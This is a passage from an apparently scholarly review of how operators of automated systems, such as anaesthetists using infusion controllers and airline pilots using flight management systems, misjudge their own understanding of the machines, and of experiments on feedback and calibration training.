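The patient's systolic pressure fell below 60. Extra fluid did not help, but repeated doses of drugs that raise blood pressure did, and the team quickly put the patient on the heart-lung machine. The patient came to no lasting harm. According to Cook and Woods, the physicians had picked an ideal drug to counteract nitroprusside without knowing that nitroprusside was the problem.

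They had ruled the controller out because they had switched it off, and little prompted them to reconsider. The controller's sensor covered the drip chamber, an aluminium shield hid the shrinking bag, and with several devices side by side it was hard to trace which tube led where. All three obscured the drug's flow, so better alarm messages alone would not have made the flow easy to observe.

These physicians were fairly experienced with the device and were certainly wrong about it, but it is harder to say what kind of mistake they made. They may have had a buggy mental model in which "off" always stopped the drug. Or they may have known that cutting the power does not close the tube, but failed to think of it while the patient's blood pressure was collapsing. Cook and Woods lean towards the second explanation. They present the incident mainly as an example of how attention works under pressure,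 and suggest that the physicians might have questioned what "off" meant in a less demanding situation.

While looking for the cause of a life-threatening emergency, the physicians passed over a device that had been delivering a blood-pressure drug minutes earlier. Presumably they had dismissed it because they were confident that "off" stopped the flow, but they would have behaved the same way if they had never considered whether it did.

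Knowing how the case ended probably distorts judgements about what the physicians should have noticed, including whether they should have checked the bag. Woods and Cook describe a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anaesthetists consistently rated care as substandard when the case ended badly and as acceptable when the same care ended neutrally. The reconstruction of the controller's behaviour is more reliable, because researchers can assemble the same device wrongly and see what it displays. The physicians' account of what they believed is weaker evidence, because they gave it after learning where the drug went.

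### What the controllers' users did and did not know

The nitroprusside case was one of several in which this model of controller delivered a drug when it should have been off or halted. Cook, Woods and Howie reported on the incidents in 1992, and Moll van Charante and colleagues published further work on the device in 1993. The researchers debriefed the physicians and watched the controller in use during heart surgery. Woods and colleagues summarise both studies without giving the number of incidents or physicians.

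The controller had three buttons, each with several functions, and a small screen for the target rate and messages. Alarms were very common. The same problem could produce different messages depending on the mode, which the controller did not display. After a series of alarms, physicians found it very hard to tell whether the patient had received any drug between them. Alarms were most frequent as the patient came off the heart-lung machine, when the anaesthetist is busiest and the controller was supposed to help most.

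Physicians did not know about several quirks in how the device regulated the flow. For example, it could overshoot the target at slow settings, and its control became erratic when staff moved the patient. The researchers seem to have found that physicians were unaware of these quirks by talking to users and observing them, not by testing their knowledge. Being unaware of the overshoot is also not the same as being overconfident.

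The physicians were partly well calibrated. They knew that gaps in their knowledge of the controller could lead to mistakes, but they did not know where those gaps were. Woods and colleagues write that users seemed "quite aware" that setup was error-prone and that a mistake there could leave the device not working when they needed it. The users took precautions, but most of these did not work.

One step in the setup shows why the general awareness did not help much. Setup took eleven steps, from hanging the bag to switching on the power, and the ninth was to close a small wheel on a clip that pinched the tubing. The device's structure did not suggest that this was necessary, and the instruction was on a single page of a 40-page manual. Some physicians didn't know the step existed, and others forgot it. If they left it out, the assembled device looked the same, and they could check for the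 mistake only by taking the device completely apart again.

The omission contributed to one incident, although Woods and colleagues think a software bug was probably the critical event. Later observation showed that physicians could still easily forget the step, which is some evidence that ignorance was not the whole problem. An anaesthetist who knows about the clip still has to remember it while setting up dozens of pieces of equipment under time pressure, with no reminder from the device. Training could make more people aware of the step, but they still couldn't see whether they had done it.

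### A monitor whose users noticed the problem

In the best-documented observational study of the group, *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (Cook and Woods, 1996), the users were not obviously wrong about how well they understood the system. Cook and Woods studied physicians learning to use a new computerised system for monitoring patients in heart surgery. They followed 22 operations, most of which used a heart-lung machine. They used process tracing, which follows what people do with a system step by step and relates it to what is happening in the operation at the time.

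In the new system, a single screen of windows and menus replaced separate instruments with their own displays. Woods and colleagues, in an account of this research, explain that all the data were still available but were harder to observe. A physician who used to glance across a row of instruments now had to call up related measurements one after another, and a window could cover a reading that the physician needed to watch. Handling the display also took the most effort when the patient was least stable and the physician had the least attention to spare.

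The physicians noticed this. They kept to one fixed screen layout, used the menus in quiet periods, and learned a few set routines to avoid getting lost. These adaptations suggest that they knew reasonably well what they could not safely do with the system in a crisis.

The adaptations could still cause miscalibration later. A physician who never leaves the default screen will not find out what the other screens do, and sticking to a few familiar methods is one of the three ways Cook and Woods think gaps stay hidden. Showing that this happened would have required asking the physicians what they believed about the functions they avoided, but the study concentrated on the extra work the system created and how people coped with it. Obradovich and Woods (1996), in *Users as designers*, looked at similar coping with a computerised infusion device for women at risk of giving birth prematurely,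 so the pattern also occurred outside heart surgery.

The difference between the monitor and the other devices suggests that people may be fairly good at noticing when they have lost feedback but bad at noticing when they never had it. When a window covers the blood pressure reading, the physician can see that the reading is missing. When a humidifier changes mode, or a controller lets a drug flow unchecked, nothing shows the physician that information is missing. Three devices are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not set out to test it.

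### Feedback, complexity and training

All of these devices were complicated and gave little feedback, so the observations can't separate the effects of the two problems. A mode light on the humidifier would have improved the feedback, but users would still have needed to learn four alarm conditions and several ways to reset them. A single reset button for every alarm would have removed most of the need to understand the modes, but it would not have given users any more information about them. Either change might have helped the five physicians, but the interviews don't show which would have helped more.

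Limited training is another possible explanation. The humidifier's users had attended one session from the manufacturer, and staff got little formal training on each of the many devices around them. A good two-hour course might have cleared up most of the misunderstandings, whatever the display looked like, but a hospital can't realistically run one for every humidifier. A large part of the appeal of well-designed feedback is that it teaches people while they work.

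Experience did not obviously fill the gap. The new owners of adaptive cruise control in the AAA Foundation's research learned a good deal in six months, so one or two months with a humidifier may have been too short. But in the researchers' later observations everyone still used the power switch, which suggests that the physicians had stopped learning once they found something that worked. They also liked the humidifier, which was quicker to set up than the old one and caused less trouble with condensation.

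Cook and colleagues point out that changes to the humidifier's software could correct the problems they found in the laboratory. They could therefore have run a fairer test by comparing physicians who used the humidifier with a mode display to physicians who used it without one.

### Later infusion devices

Infusion pumps have changed a good deal since these studies. *Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event* describes "smart" pumps, which store a library of drugs with dose limits and sound an alarm when a setting breaches one. The article also reports a free flow of drug caused by wrongly loaded tubing. Dose limits guard against wrongly entered settings, but they don't necessarily stop a drug from running through the tubing regardless of the setting, which was also the problem with the nitroprusside.

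Clinicians can be wrong about an infusion even when every pump is working correctly. Suppose two pumps each deliver 5 millilitres an hour into a shared tube, so that the fluid in the tube is half drug A and half drug B. A nurse raises A to 15. The total flow is now 20 millilitres an hour, but the fluid already in the tube is still half B, so until that fluid clears, the patient receives B at 10 millilitres an hour, twice the intended rate. If the shared tube holds 1 millilitre, this lasts for three minutes. The display on pump B reads 5 throughout because it shows the pump's rate, not the rate at which B reaches the patient.

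Gevers, Konings and colleagues asked a panel of clinicians to predict this kind of effect, in a study summarised by IVTeam, a website about intravenous therapy. When the researchers changed the flow of one liquid, 44% of the panel wrongly predicted what would happen to the delivery of the other. With a very small catheter, nobody correctly predicted the error in the dose. This is a better measure of misunderstanding than the humidifier interviews, because each clinician had to give an answer that the researchers could mark right or wrong. The study would also have tested calibration if the clinicians had rated their confidence in each prediction.

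The researchers then showed the panel a tool that displays the deviations, and the clinicians said they now had a better idea of what to expect. This is encouraging, but people can be wrong about how well they understand something, so a second round of predictions would be more convincing.

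## Surveys and simulator studies of airline pilots

Researchers could survey hundreds of airline pilots and use a flight simulator to choose which situations every pilot faced, two advantages over the operating-room studies. Most of this work concerns the flight management system, a set of linked computers that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from shortly after takeoff until landing.

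### The flight management system

Pilots of the Boeing 737-300, the aircraft in the best-known studies, give the system instructions in two places. They enter the route, with its altitudes and speeds, on a keyboard unit whose small screen shows one page of data at a time. When air traffic control wants an immediate change, such as a new heading, they can make it more quickly by turning a knob and pressing a button on the mode control panel.

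The system offers at least five ways of changing altitude. In vertical navigation mode, it calculates a climb or descent path from the programmed route and follows it. In vertical speed mode, it holds the rate of climb or descent that the pilot selected. It can also change modes without a command from either pilot. If the selected climb is too steep, the aircraft loses speed, and the system switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode to protect the airspeed. The rate of climb may then change dramatically.

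Mode annunciations, which are abbreviations on each pilot's attitude display, show which modes are active. To know what the aircraft will do next, a pilot also needs the target values. These may be on the panel or on a keyboard page that isn't currently displayed, and sometimes the panel's value overrides the programmed one. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a NASA report that brings together their early pilot studies, accept that all the necessary data may be somewhere in the cockpit. Like Norman, they criticize the system's observability, because finding and combining the data takes effort that a busy pilot can't always spare.

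### What pilots report

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) describes a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. A "glass cockpit" has computer screens in place of most of the dials. Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, but only about 20% agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. So at least 35% reported surprises without agreeing that they had gaps in their understanding. Some of them could have been right, since a pilot who understands a mode perfectly can still forget that it is on.

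Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots with less than 1,200 hours of line experience, 28% disagreed with the second statement, compared with 67% of those with more.

Only 135 of the 887 pilots (15%) replied, so the percentages may not be typical of the airline. Pilots who had recently had a bad surprise were probably more willing to reply, which would exaggerate the problem. But pilots can't report gaps in their understanding that they haven't discovered, which would make the problem look smaller.

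The pilots' descriptions of particular surprises are more useful than the ratings. Sarter and Woods sorted the descriptions by type, and the main types were as follows.

| Type of problem | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical navigation | About 60 | Pilots could not picture the descent path that the system had calculated, so they could not anticipate what the aircraft would do |
| Rejected data entries | 54 | The airline was running three software versions, and they did not all accept the same format |
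| Uncommanded mode changes | 28 | The system left vertical speed mode to protect the airspeed |
| Rarely used features | 14 | Pilots did not understand how to use a required time of arrival |
| Keeping track of active targets | 10 | A pilot forgot to set a lower altitude on the panel, so the aircraft did not begin its programmed descent |
| Data not carried between pages | 9 | A pilot reduced the cruise speed but not the descent speed, so the aircraft accelerated as it began to descend |

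In one of the vertical navigation cases, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the planned altitude in the keyboard unit. The aircraft flew past the point where its descent should have started, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots found the reason. They then started the descent themselves, and the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to regain the path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

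Rejected entries frustrate pilots but don't leave them falsely confident, because a pilot who sees "Invalid Entry" knows at once that something is wrong, though not what the right format is. Pilots who can name a mode they don't understand also judge their understanding of it correctly, so the survey partly records gaps that pilots already knew about.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions of their training for the 737-300. With few exceptions, the pilots had trouble with basic operations only in the early sessions. In the later ones, their mistakes and questions mostly involved how the system's parts worked together. The training taught them "recipes" for particular tasks, and they could often follow a recipe without knowing why it worked.

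The observations also showed a social reason why gaps in pilots' understanding stayed hidden. In six of the crews, only one pilot had flown a glass cockpit before, and the other sometimes kept questions to himself because he felt he was slowing the training down.

### A flight designed to expose the gaps

Sarter and Woods designed a simulator flight around the problems that the survey and training sessions had revealed. Twenty volunteers from the airline each spent about an hour flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did. When the workload was low, the researchers also asked the pilots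 what they would do, or what they expected the system to do, in situations that the simulator did not present.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument landing or entering altitude restrictions. Their results on the less routine questions were very different.

| Question | Fully correct | The other pilots |
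|---|---|---|
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Which two main mode annunciations will appear during takeoff? | 5 | 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| When does go-around mode become available during landing? | 5 | 8 knew that it depended on altitude but not which altitude, 4 had no idea, 3 gave a wrong condition |
| How can you leave approach mode after it has captured the landing beams? | 3 | 3 named two of the three ways, 7 knew none, 7 named at least one that works and at least one that doesn't |
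| How does the system control speed in each of the two types of programmed descent? | 9 for one type, 8 for the other | |

The question about the aborted takeoff concerns the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically. Below 64 knots, it pushes the levers towards takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. From 64 knots, the pilot can position them by hand. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the engines' thrust and brake. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised they had left it out, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case. One of the four pilots who gave the right procedure thought it was simply standard and did not know its purpose.

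Thirteen of the pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Three others understood it but failed to apply what they knew, an example of what Cook and Woods call inert knowledge. Sarter and Woods had seen the same problem in training, where a pilot could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but struggled to apply this to an aborted one.

The results may overstate the danger, since the pilots were describing an abort instead of performing one. In a real abort the levers would have moved under the pilot's hand, which is clearer feedback than an abbreviation on a screen. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubt that someone who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them back.

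The question about approach mode has a more obvious practical use. In this mode the aircraft follows two radio beams down to the runway, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for height. If air traffic control orders a turn to avoid another aircraft, the pilot has to leave the mode quickly, but neither pressing its button again nor selecting an ordinary heading or altitude mode works. Six pilots in the survey had reported being unable to leave the mode when they had to. One of their crews eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems.

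The 14 experienced pilots did clearly better than the six trainees on only three of the tasks, although with so few trainees the study could have missed moderate differences. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate the mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

In one task, a workaround could hide gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation. The pilots had to fly outward from a radio beacon along a given bearing. The programmed navigation mode can do this only if the pilot first creates a waypoint on the bearing, because the system flies only towards waypoints. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots instead chose a simpler mode on the panel, which was the faster choice at low altitude. When asked to use the programmed mode, half of them had difficulty.

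### Were the pilots overconfident?

Sarter and Woods report "some indications" of miscalibration in their results. They did not ask the pilots how sure they were of each answer, so they could not calculate overconfidence or a calibration index. They inferred miscalibration from some pilots' remarks after the flight about gaps in their understanding that they had never noticed, and from a comparison between the simulator results and the earlier surveys. The pilots, especially those with line experience, had more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than the surveys had led Sarter and Woods to expect.

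The surveys and the simulator study involved different people, which weakens the comparison between them. In the 737-300 survey, 39% of pilots disagreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. In the simulator, 65% did not understand the autothrottle. If both percentages held for the same group of pilots, as few as 4% (39 + 65 − 100) might have both denied having gaps and misunderstood the autothrottle. Nearly all the pilots who misunderstood it could have admitted to gaps or been neutral.

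The case is stronger for experienced pilots. In the survey, 67% of those with at least 1,200 hours denied having gaps. Sarter and Woods do not list the autothrottle among the tasks on which experience made a major difference, so 65% of experienced pilots may have misunderstood it too. If so, at least 32% would have denied having gaps while misunderstanding the autothrottle, and so been mistaken about their own understanding. This estimate is still rough, because it combines a survey of 37 such pilots with a simulator group that had somewhat less experience on average, but it supports the suggestion that confidence grew faster than knowledge.

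Some of the answers are evidence in the other direction. Of the 15 pilots who did not know when go-around mode becomes available, 12 said that they had no idea or knew that they had forgotten the altitude, and only three gave a wrong answer. On approach mode, seven pilots knew of no method, seven included a method that would fail, and the rest named only working methods. (In their discussion, Sarter and Woods say that 14 pilots suggested a method that would fail, without explaining the difference.) Many of these pilots evidently recognised the limits of their knowledge when someone asked about a specific case, but they may have had no reason to ask themselves the question beforehand.

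Sarter and Woods picked situations that they already knew to be troublesome, so their questions probably exaggerate pilots' overconfidence, as in the humidifier interviews. A fairer test would include ordinary situations about as often as pilots meet them, but finding the rare gaps in understanding that matter would then take many more simulator hours.

Sarter and Woods say only that poor feedback "could be a factor" in pilots' misjudging what they understand, alongside workarounds and the rarity of situations that reveal gaps in their knowledge. All 20 pilots had the same displays, so the study could not show whether better displays would have helped them judge their own understanding more accurately.

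### Failing to look and failing to understand

Pilots can lose mode awareness because they don't look at the annunciations, or because they look but don't understand them. A more conspicuous display might help pilots who don't look, but those who misunderstand what they see need a display that explains more, or better training.

In one simulated failure, the glideslope signal disappeared at about 3,000 feet during the final descent. The main sign was that the glideslope indicator and guidance bars vanished from the attitude display, while the aircraft went on descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they reasonably conclude that removing a symbol is a bad way to indicate a failure.

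Pilots could notice the failure without understanding it. Sarter and Woods report that 54% of the pilots knew what the failure would lead to at that altitude, and 15% knew what would be different below 1,500 feet, where the autopilots disconnect. These percentages fit a group of 13 pilots rather than 20, so presumably some pilots were not asked the questions.

A later study used eye tracking to separate the two problems. In the talk *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000), a human factors specialist at Boeing, described how a team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulator flight, then tested their mental model of the automation. Three times during the flight, the researchers artificially changed a mode annunciation to see whether the pilots would notice. These changes were a clever test because a false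 annunciation looks wrong only to someone who reads it and knows what it should be.

The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode annunciations. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the system changed modes. At other times they looked at the annunciation but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Both explanations are therefore partly right. Mumaw and Billman cite this research in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* as evidence that looking at an indication may not be enough for awareness or understanding. They also note that someone can be aware of information without looking at it directly. For example, a pilot who has just felt the aircraft level off may not need to read that it has.

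The two problems can also reinforce each other. Mumaw describes monitoring as "knowledge-driven", because a pilot who expects a mode change knows when and where to look for it. A pilot with a buggy mental model may therefore not look, and so miss the feedback that might have corrected the model. If this happens, we cannot tell from eye movements alone which problem came first.

Inattention offers a simpler explanation for some of the failures. The Flight Safety Foundation, which publishes safety research for airlines, mentions past studies in which pilots using automated cockpits sometimes could not answer basic questions, or even say where they were. That could happen even to pilots who understood the flight management system. It sounds more like the difficulty Bainbridge described of keeping watch when very little happens.

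Sarter and Woods then studied the Airbus A320, whose automation had more authority than the 737's, with a survey in 1997 and a full-mission simulator study in 2000. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and because this automation acted more independently, there were more occasions when pilots could intervene late or not at all.

Woods and Sarter (1998) reviewed their research up to that survey in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They concluded that crews generally discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. The aircraft's behaviour is also feedback, and hard to misread, but it may come too late for the crew to recover. Woods and Sarter think surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command,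 the crew has gaps in its mental model, and the feedback is weak. Because they describe these factors as acting together, their account does not require weak feedback to be the main cause.

### A hidden fuel leak

Researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory tested a situation similar to Norman's fuel-leak case in a much more automated aircraft. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) put ten two-pilot Airbus A330 crews through a simulated Atlantic crossing. The A330 normally manages its fuel with almost no help from the crew. In the simulator, this automation failed while fuel was leaking at 1.5 kilograms a second, and the confusing failures obscured the leak.

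The crews did not land, so Mohrmann and colleagues calculated how much fuel each would have had left, based on its stated plan for diverting to another airport. The best crew would have arrived with about 4,500 kilograms, and the worst would have run out on the way. The crews lost between 41% and 94% of the fuel that could leak away, and their routes to an airport were 6% to 49% longer than necessary.

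Crews generally did better if they understood how fuel systems work, even when their knowledge was not specific to the A330. They could work out which checklists applied and when those checklists stopped being useful. Other crews waited for further warnings or followed a procedure, believing it would eventually make the situation clear. The differences did not follow directly from experience or rank.

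Mohrmann and colleagues also measured something close to confidence with a questionnaire after the flight. On average, pilots felt in control of the automation and believed they had a good overview of it, but they were less sure that they knew its role. Their answers were not significantly related to how well they performed. This is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a correlation across ten crews would have to be above about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The questions were also about cockpit automation in general, not the fuel system.

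The researchers observed overconfidence more directly in some of the less experienced pilots. These pilots became more surprised and confused when the system did not respond to a checklist step as they expected. In the middle of an emergency, this feedback did not immediately improve their understanding of the fuel system. Feedback that corrected their mistaken beliefs at a quiet moment might have been more useful, because they would have had time to think about it.

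### What pilots learn from a surprise

If surprises correct pilots' mental models, the gaps should shrink with experience, at a rate that depends partly on how often surprises occur. *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts's survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found that the average pilot has about three a year and that they rarely have serious consequences. The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. At that rate, pilots would be slow to learn about a system with so many modes, especially if each surprise involves a different one.

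De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. One is complacency, in which pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other is that pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. De Boer and Dekker favour the second. Of the pilots who described their latest surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, without an alert or a colleague's help, and 59% said the surprise had not changed their trust in the system. About 21% (38 of 180) named too much trust or complacency as a cause.

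These answers do not rule out complacency. Pilots can report only the surprises that somebody noticed, and complacent pilots have difficulty recognising their own complacency. But unchanged trust could also be very well calibrated, because one harmless surprise in a hundred flights gives a pilot little reason to trust the system much less.

Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the cases, much more often than their own lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. De Boer and Dekker think that most of these supposed malfunctions were really misunderstandings, because aircraft systems are so reliable. If they are right, many pilots who are surprised by the automation blame a glitch and keep the mistaken belief that caused the surprise. However, De Boer and Dekker did not check the reports against maintenance records, and a failed sensor can also make automation behave strangely. Their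 interpretation is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about how often the pilots were wrong, which the study did not measure.

Mumaw gives several reasons why pilots find it hard to learn about the automation in everyday flying. They get too little feedback about the system's state, have to infer its underlying structure, and have nobody to teach them. The system is also so complex that its behaviour can seem inconsistent. Since poor feedback is only one of these obstacles, an instructor in the cockpit might help as much as a new display.

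Asking pilots to explain a surprise is a good way to find out what they have learned. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots questionnaires describing five events in which the automation had worked properly but done something unexpected. Each pilot had to explain the event that happened after takeoff and two of the other four. The researchers analysed 178 of the questionnaires.

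| The event | Gave only acceptable explanations | Gave no acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the localizer beam instead of joining it | 83% | 9% |
| The aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot sets a lower altitude | 49% | 42% |
| The aircraft does not turn when the pilot selects a new heading just after takeoff | 48% | 32% |
| The aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% | 58% |
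| The aircraft misses an altitude restriction during a programmed descent | 21% | 61% |

Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to complexity. The first event, in which the autopilot overshoots the localizer, is easy to understand because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot it for the same reasons. The last two events depend on how the flight management computer stores and processes its data. But pilots also can't see these data or calculations, so the events that were hardest to explain also had the poorest feedback. Complexity and feedback are therefore confounded here, as they were in the operating-room studies.

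On average, the pilots said they knew a "moderate" to "large" amount about aircraft automation, and fewer than 5% rated their knowledge as small or very small. They were not necessarily overconfident, since a pilot can know a good deal about automation and still fail to explain why it missed an altitude restriction. Mauro and colleagues did not ask how sure the pilots were of each explanation, and they put wrong explanations, blank answers and admissions of not knowing in one category, so the results do not show how many pilots were confidently mistaken.

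Flight experience and training did not explain why some pilots did better than others, but pilots' opinions of the flight management system partly did. Pilots who considered it more predictable gave better explanations. The system probably seems predictable to people who understand it, in which case pilots have at least a rough sense of how well they understand it. For the programmed descent, which pilots found hardest to explain, those who did best also tended to regard the system as more complex, perhaps because they knew enough about its hidden calculations to recognize its complexity.

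## Experiments that change the feedback

The operating-room and cockpit studies could not show whether better feedback would have made people less sure of their mistaken beliefs, because nobody varied the displays. Psychologists have often varied the feedback people get on their answers to questions and measured their confidence carefully, but few of these experiments involved machines. When researchers vary a machine's display instead, the operator's actions are easiest to record, but they are only indirect evidence of what the operator understands.

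### Telling people how accurate they are

When Cook and Woods argued that feedback affects calibration, they cited *Does The Expert Know* by Wagenaar and Keren (1986). Wagenaar and Keren distinguish predictions, such as the probability of rain, from confidence ratings, which give the probability that a person's own answer is correct. They argue that researchers have often confused the two. A pilot who sees a 90% chance that the aircraft will level off at 10,000 feet is making a prediction, and he may be unsure only because air traffic control could change its instructions. A pilot who is 90% sure he knows which mode will level the aircraft off is giving a confidence rating. Knowledge calibration is about confidence ratings, and feedback that improves pilots' predictions would not necessarily improve their confidence ratings.

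"Feedback" also has several meanings in this research. Stone and Opel (2000) distinguish three in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. *Outcome feedback* shows whether a particular answer was correct. *Performance feedback* shows how accurate someone's answers are in general, for example that they were right on only 70% of the answers they called certain. *Environmental feedback* is information about the subject itself, such as a doctor learning that a high fever is associated with pneumonia. Cockpit displays mostly give environmental feedback, but they also give outcome feedback to a pilot who has already predicted what the aircraft will do.

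Performance feedback, which displays don't give, has produced the best laboratory results. In the main experiment of *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, the experimenters spent five to ten minutes going through a graph of the person's confidence and accuracy. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

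Benson and Önkal got a similar result with predictions in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Their subjects forecast 55 football games in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration improved the subjects' calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high.

People who learn this fast may only be learning to give lower confidence ratings. That would reduce overconfidence on average without helping them recognise which of their beliefs are wrong. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found evidence of this among 70 Canadian analysts who took a commercial online course. The course lasted three to four hours and combined repeated tests and feedback with exercises such as assuming that an answer is wrong and thinking of reasons why. Before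 and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of large cities and gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course, which is a form of overconfidence, and better calibrated afterwards. But on the true-or-false statements, the analysts were underconfident before the course and even more so after it. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident without making them better at monitoring what they knew. The study had no comparison group, but practice alone would not obviously explain why confidence fell where it was already too low.

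Making operators less confident about everything can do harm. Suppose a pilot is 10 points overconfident about the autothrottle and 5 points underconfident about the radios. If he lowers his confidence by 10 points on every answer, it becomes correct for the autothrottle, but he is 15 points underconfident about the radios. General caution would also have done little to help the infusion controller's users, who already knew they had gaps in their understanding but didn't know where the gaps were.

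Kelly and Mandel cite weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups with excellent calibration and timely feedback. This gives some support to the claim about operators, but these groups make the same kind of judgement repeatedly, whereas a pilot has only a few automation surprises a year, and each can involve a different mode. Badly calibrated bettors may also run out of money and stop, which would leave psychologists studying the well-calibrated ones.

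### Teaching people about the subject

A better display mainly gives operators more information about the machine, so it matters whether learning more about a subject improves calibration. Stone and Opel tested this with 84 undergraduates who knew little about art history. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks and estimated the probability that each work came from the later of two named periods. After about 45 minutes, they did the same with 100 new slides.

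In between, 29 students each received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of individual explanation. Another 30 attended a half-hour lecture on the characteristics of each period, took notes they could use later, and practised on 20 of the earlier slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task.

Half the slides were hard and half were easy, based on how an earlier group of students had done on them. Stone and Opel included both because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and much less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Training that makes questions easier can therefore seem to improve calibration when people have only become more accurate. In a 1977 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European from American handwriting. The trained group answered 71% correctly, compared with 51% for the untrained group, and had better calibration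 scores, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed to the task being easier after training. A new cockpit display could likewise appear to reduce overconfidence when it has only made the pilot's task easier.

| Slides and training | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, calibration graph | 0.19 | 0.11 | 56% | 58% |
| Hard, lecture | 0.18 | 0.18 | 57% | 71% |
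| Hard, no training | 0.19 | 0.17 | 58% | 60% |
| Easy, calibration graph | 0.04 | −0.02 | 73% | 75% |
| Easy, lecture | 0.04 | 0.11 | 74% | 81% |
| Easy, no training | 0.05 | 0.02 | 75% | 79% |

The calibration graph reduced overconfidence on the hard slides significantly more than in the untrained group. On the easy slides it left students slightly underconfident, but this change was not significantly larger than in the untrained group. The calibration index also improved, but not significantly more than without training. With only 50 slides of each type and 11 probabilities to choose from, chance adds a good deal to the index, so Stone and Opel could easily have missed a real effect.

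The lecture is the closer parallel to a better display, and its effect on confidence does not fit well with the idea that information cures overconfidence. On the easy slides, the students' mean confidence (the share correct plus overconfidence) rose from about 78% to 92% after the lecture. This was about twice the rise in accuracy, which went from 74% to 81%. On the hard slides, confidence and accuracy rose by about the same amount, so the students knew much more afterwards but were about as overconfident as before.

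Even so, the lecture improved the students' judgements overall. Stone and Opel measured this with the average squared difference between the probability a student gave and the outcome (1 if the artwork came from the later period, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. On the hard slides, the lecture group's score fell from 0.287 to 0.233, significantly more than the untrained group's. It fell because of better *discrimination*, which is how well someone's probabilities separate the cases where something happens from those where it doesn't. A doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is almost perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

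An overconfident but well-informed operator may therefore be better to have in charge than a well-calibrated one who knows very little. But the squared-difference score gives every judgement equal weight. If a display makes an anaesthetist right more often but also leads her to believe she no longer needs to look at the drug bag, her few remaining mistakes could become more dangerous.

A lecture is only partly comparable to a display. The lecture ended before the second set of slides began, and the students got no feedback on their mistakes during that set. A display keeps showing what the machine is doing while the operator works, so it can reveal a mistaken expectation when it matters.

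### A display for adaptive cruise control

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested such a display on 24 drivers in a simulator. The simulated system, modelled on a 2004 Mercedes, kept the car 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. It could use at most a third of the car's braking power, and heavy rain could temporarily blind its radar. Some drivers had a dashboard screen that continuously showed a yellow shape. Seppelt and Lee gave the others no display, rather than one like those in production cars, because those mostly showed settings, such as the chosen speed, that would not have changed during the experiment.

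Three quantities controlled the shape:

- *Time headway*, the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, set how high the shape sat on the screen.
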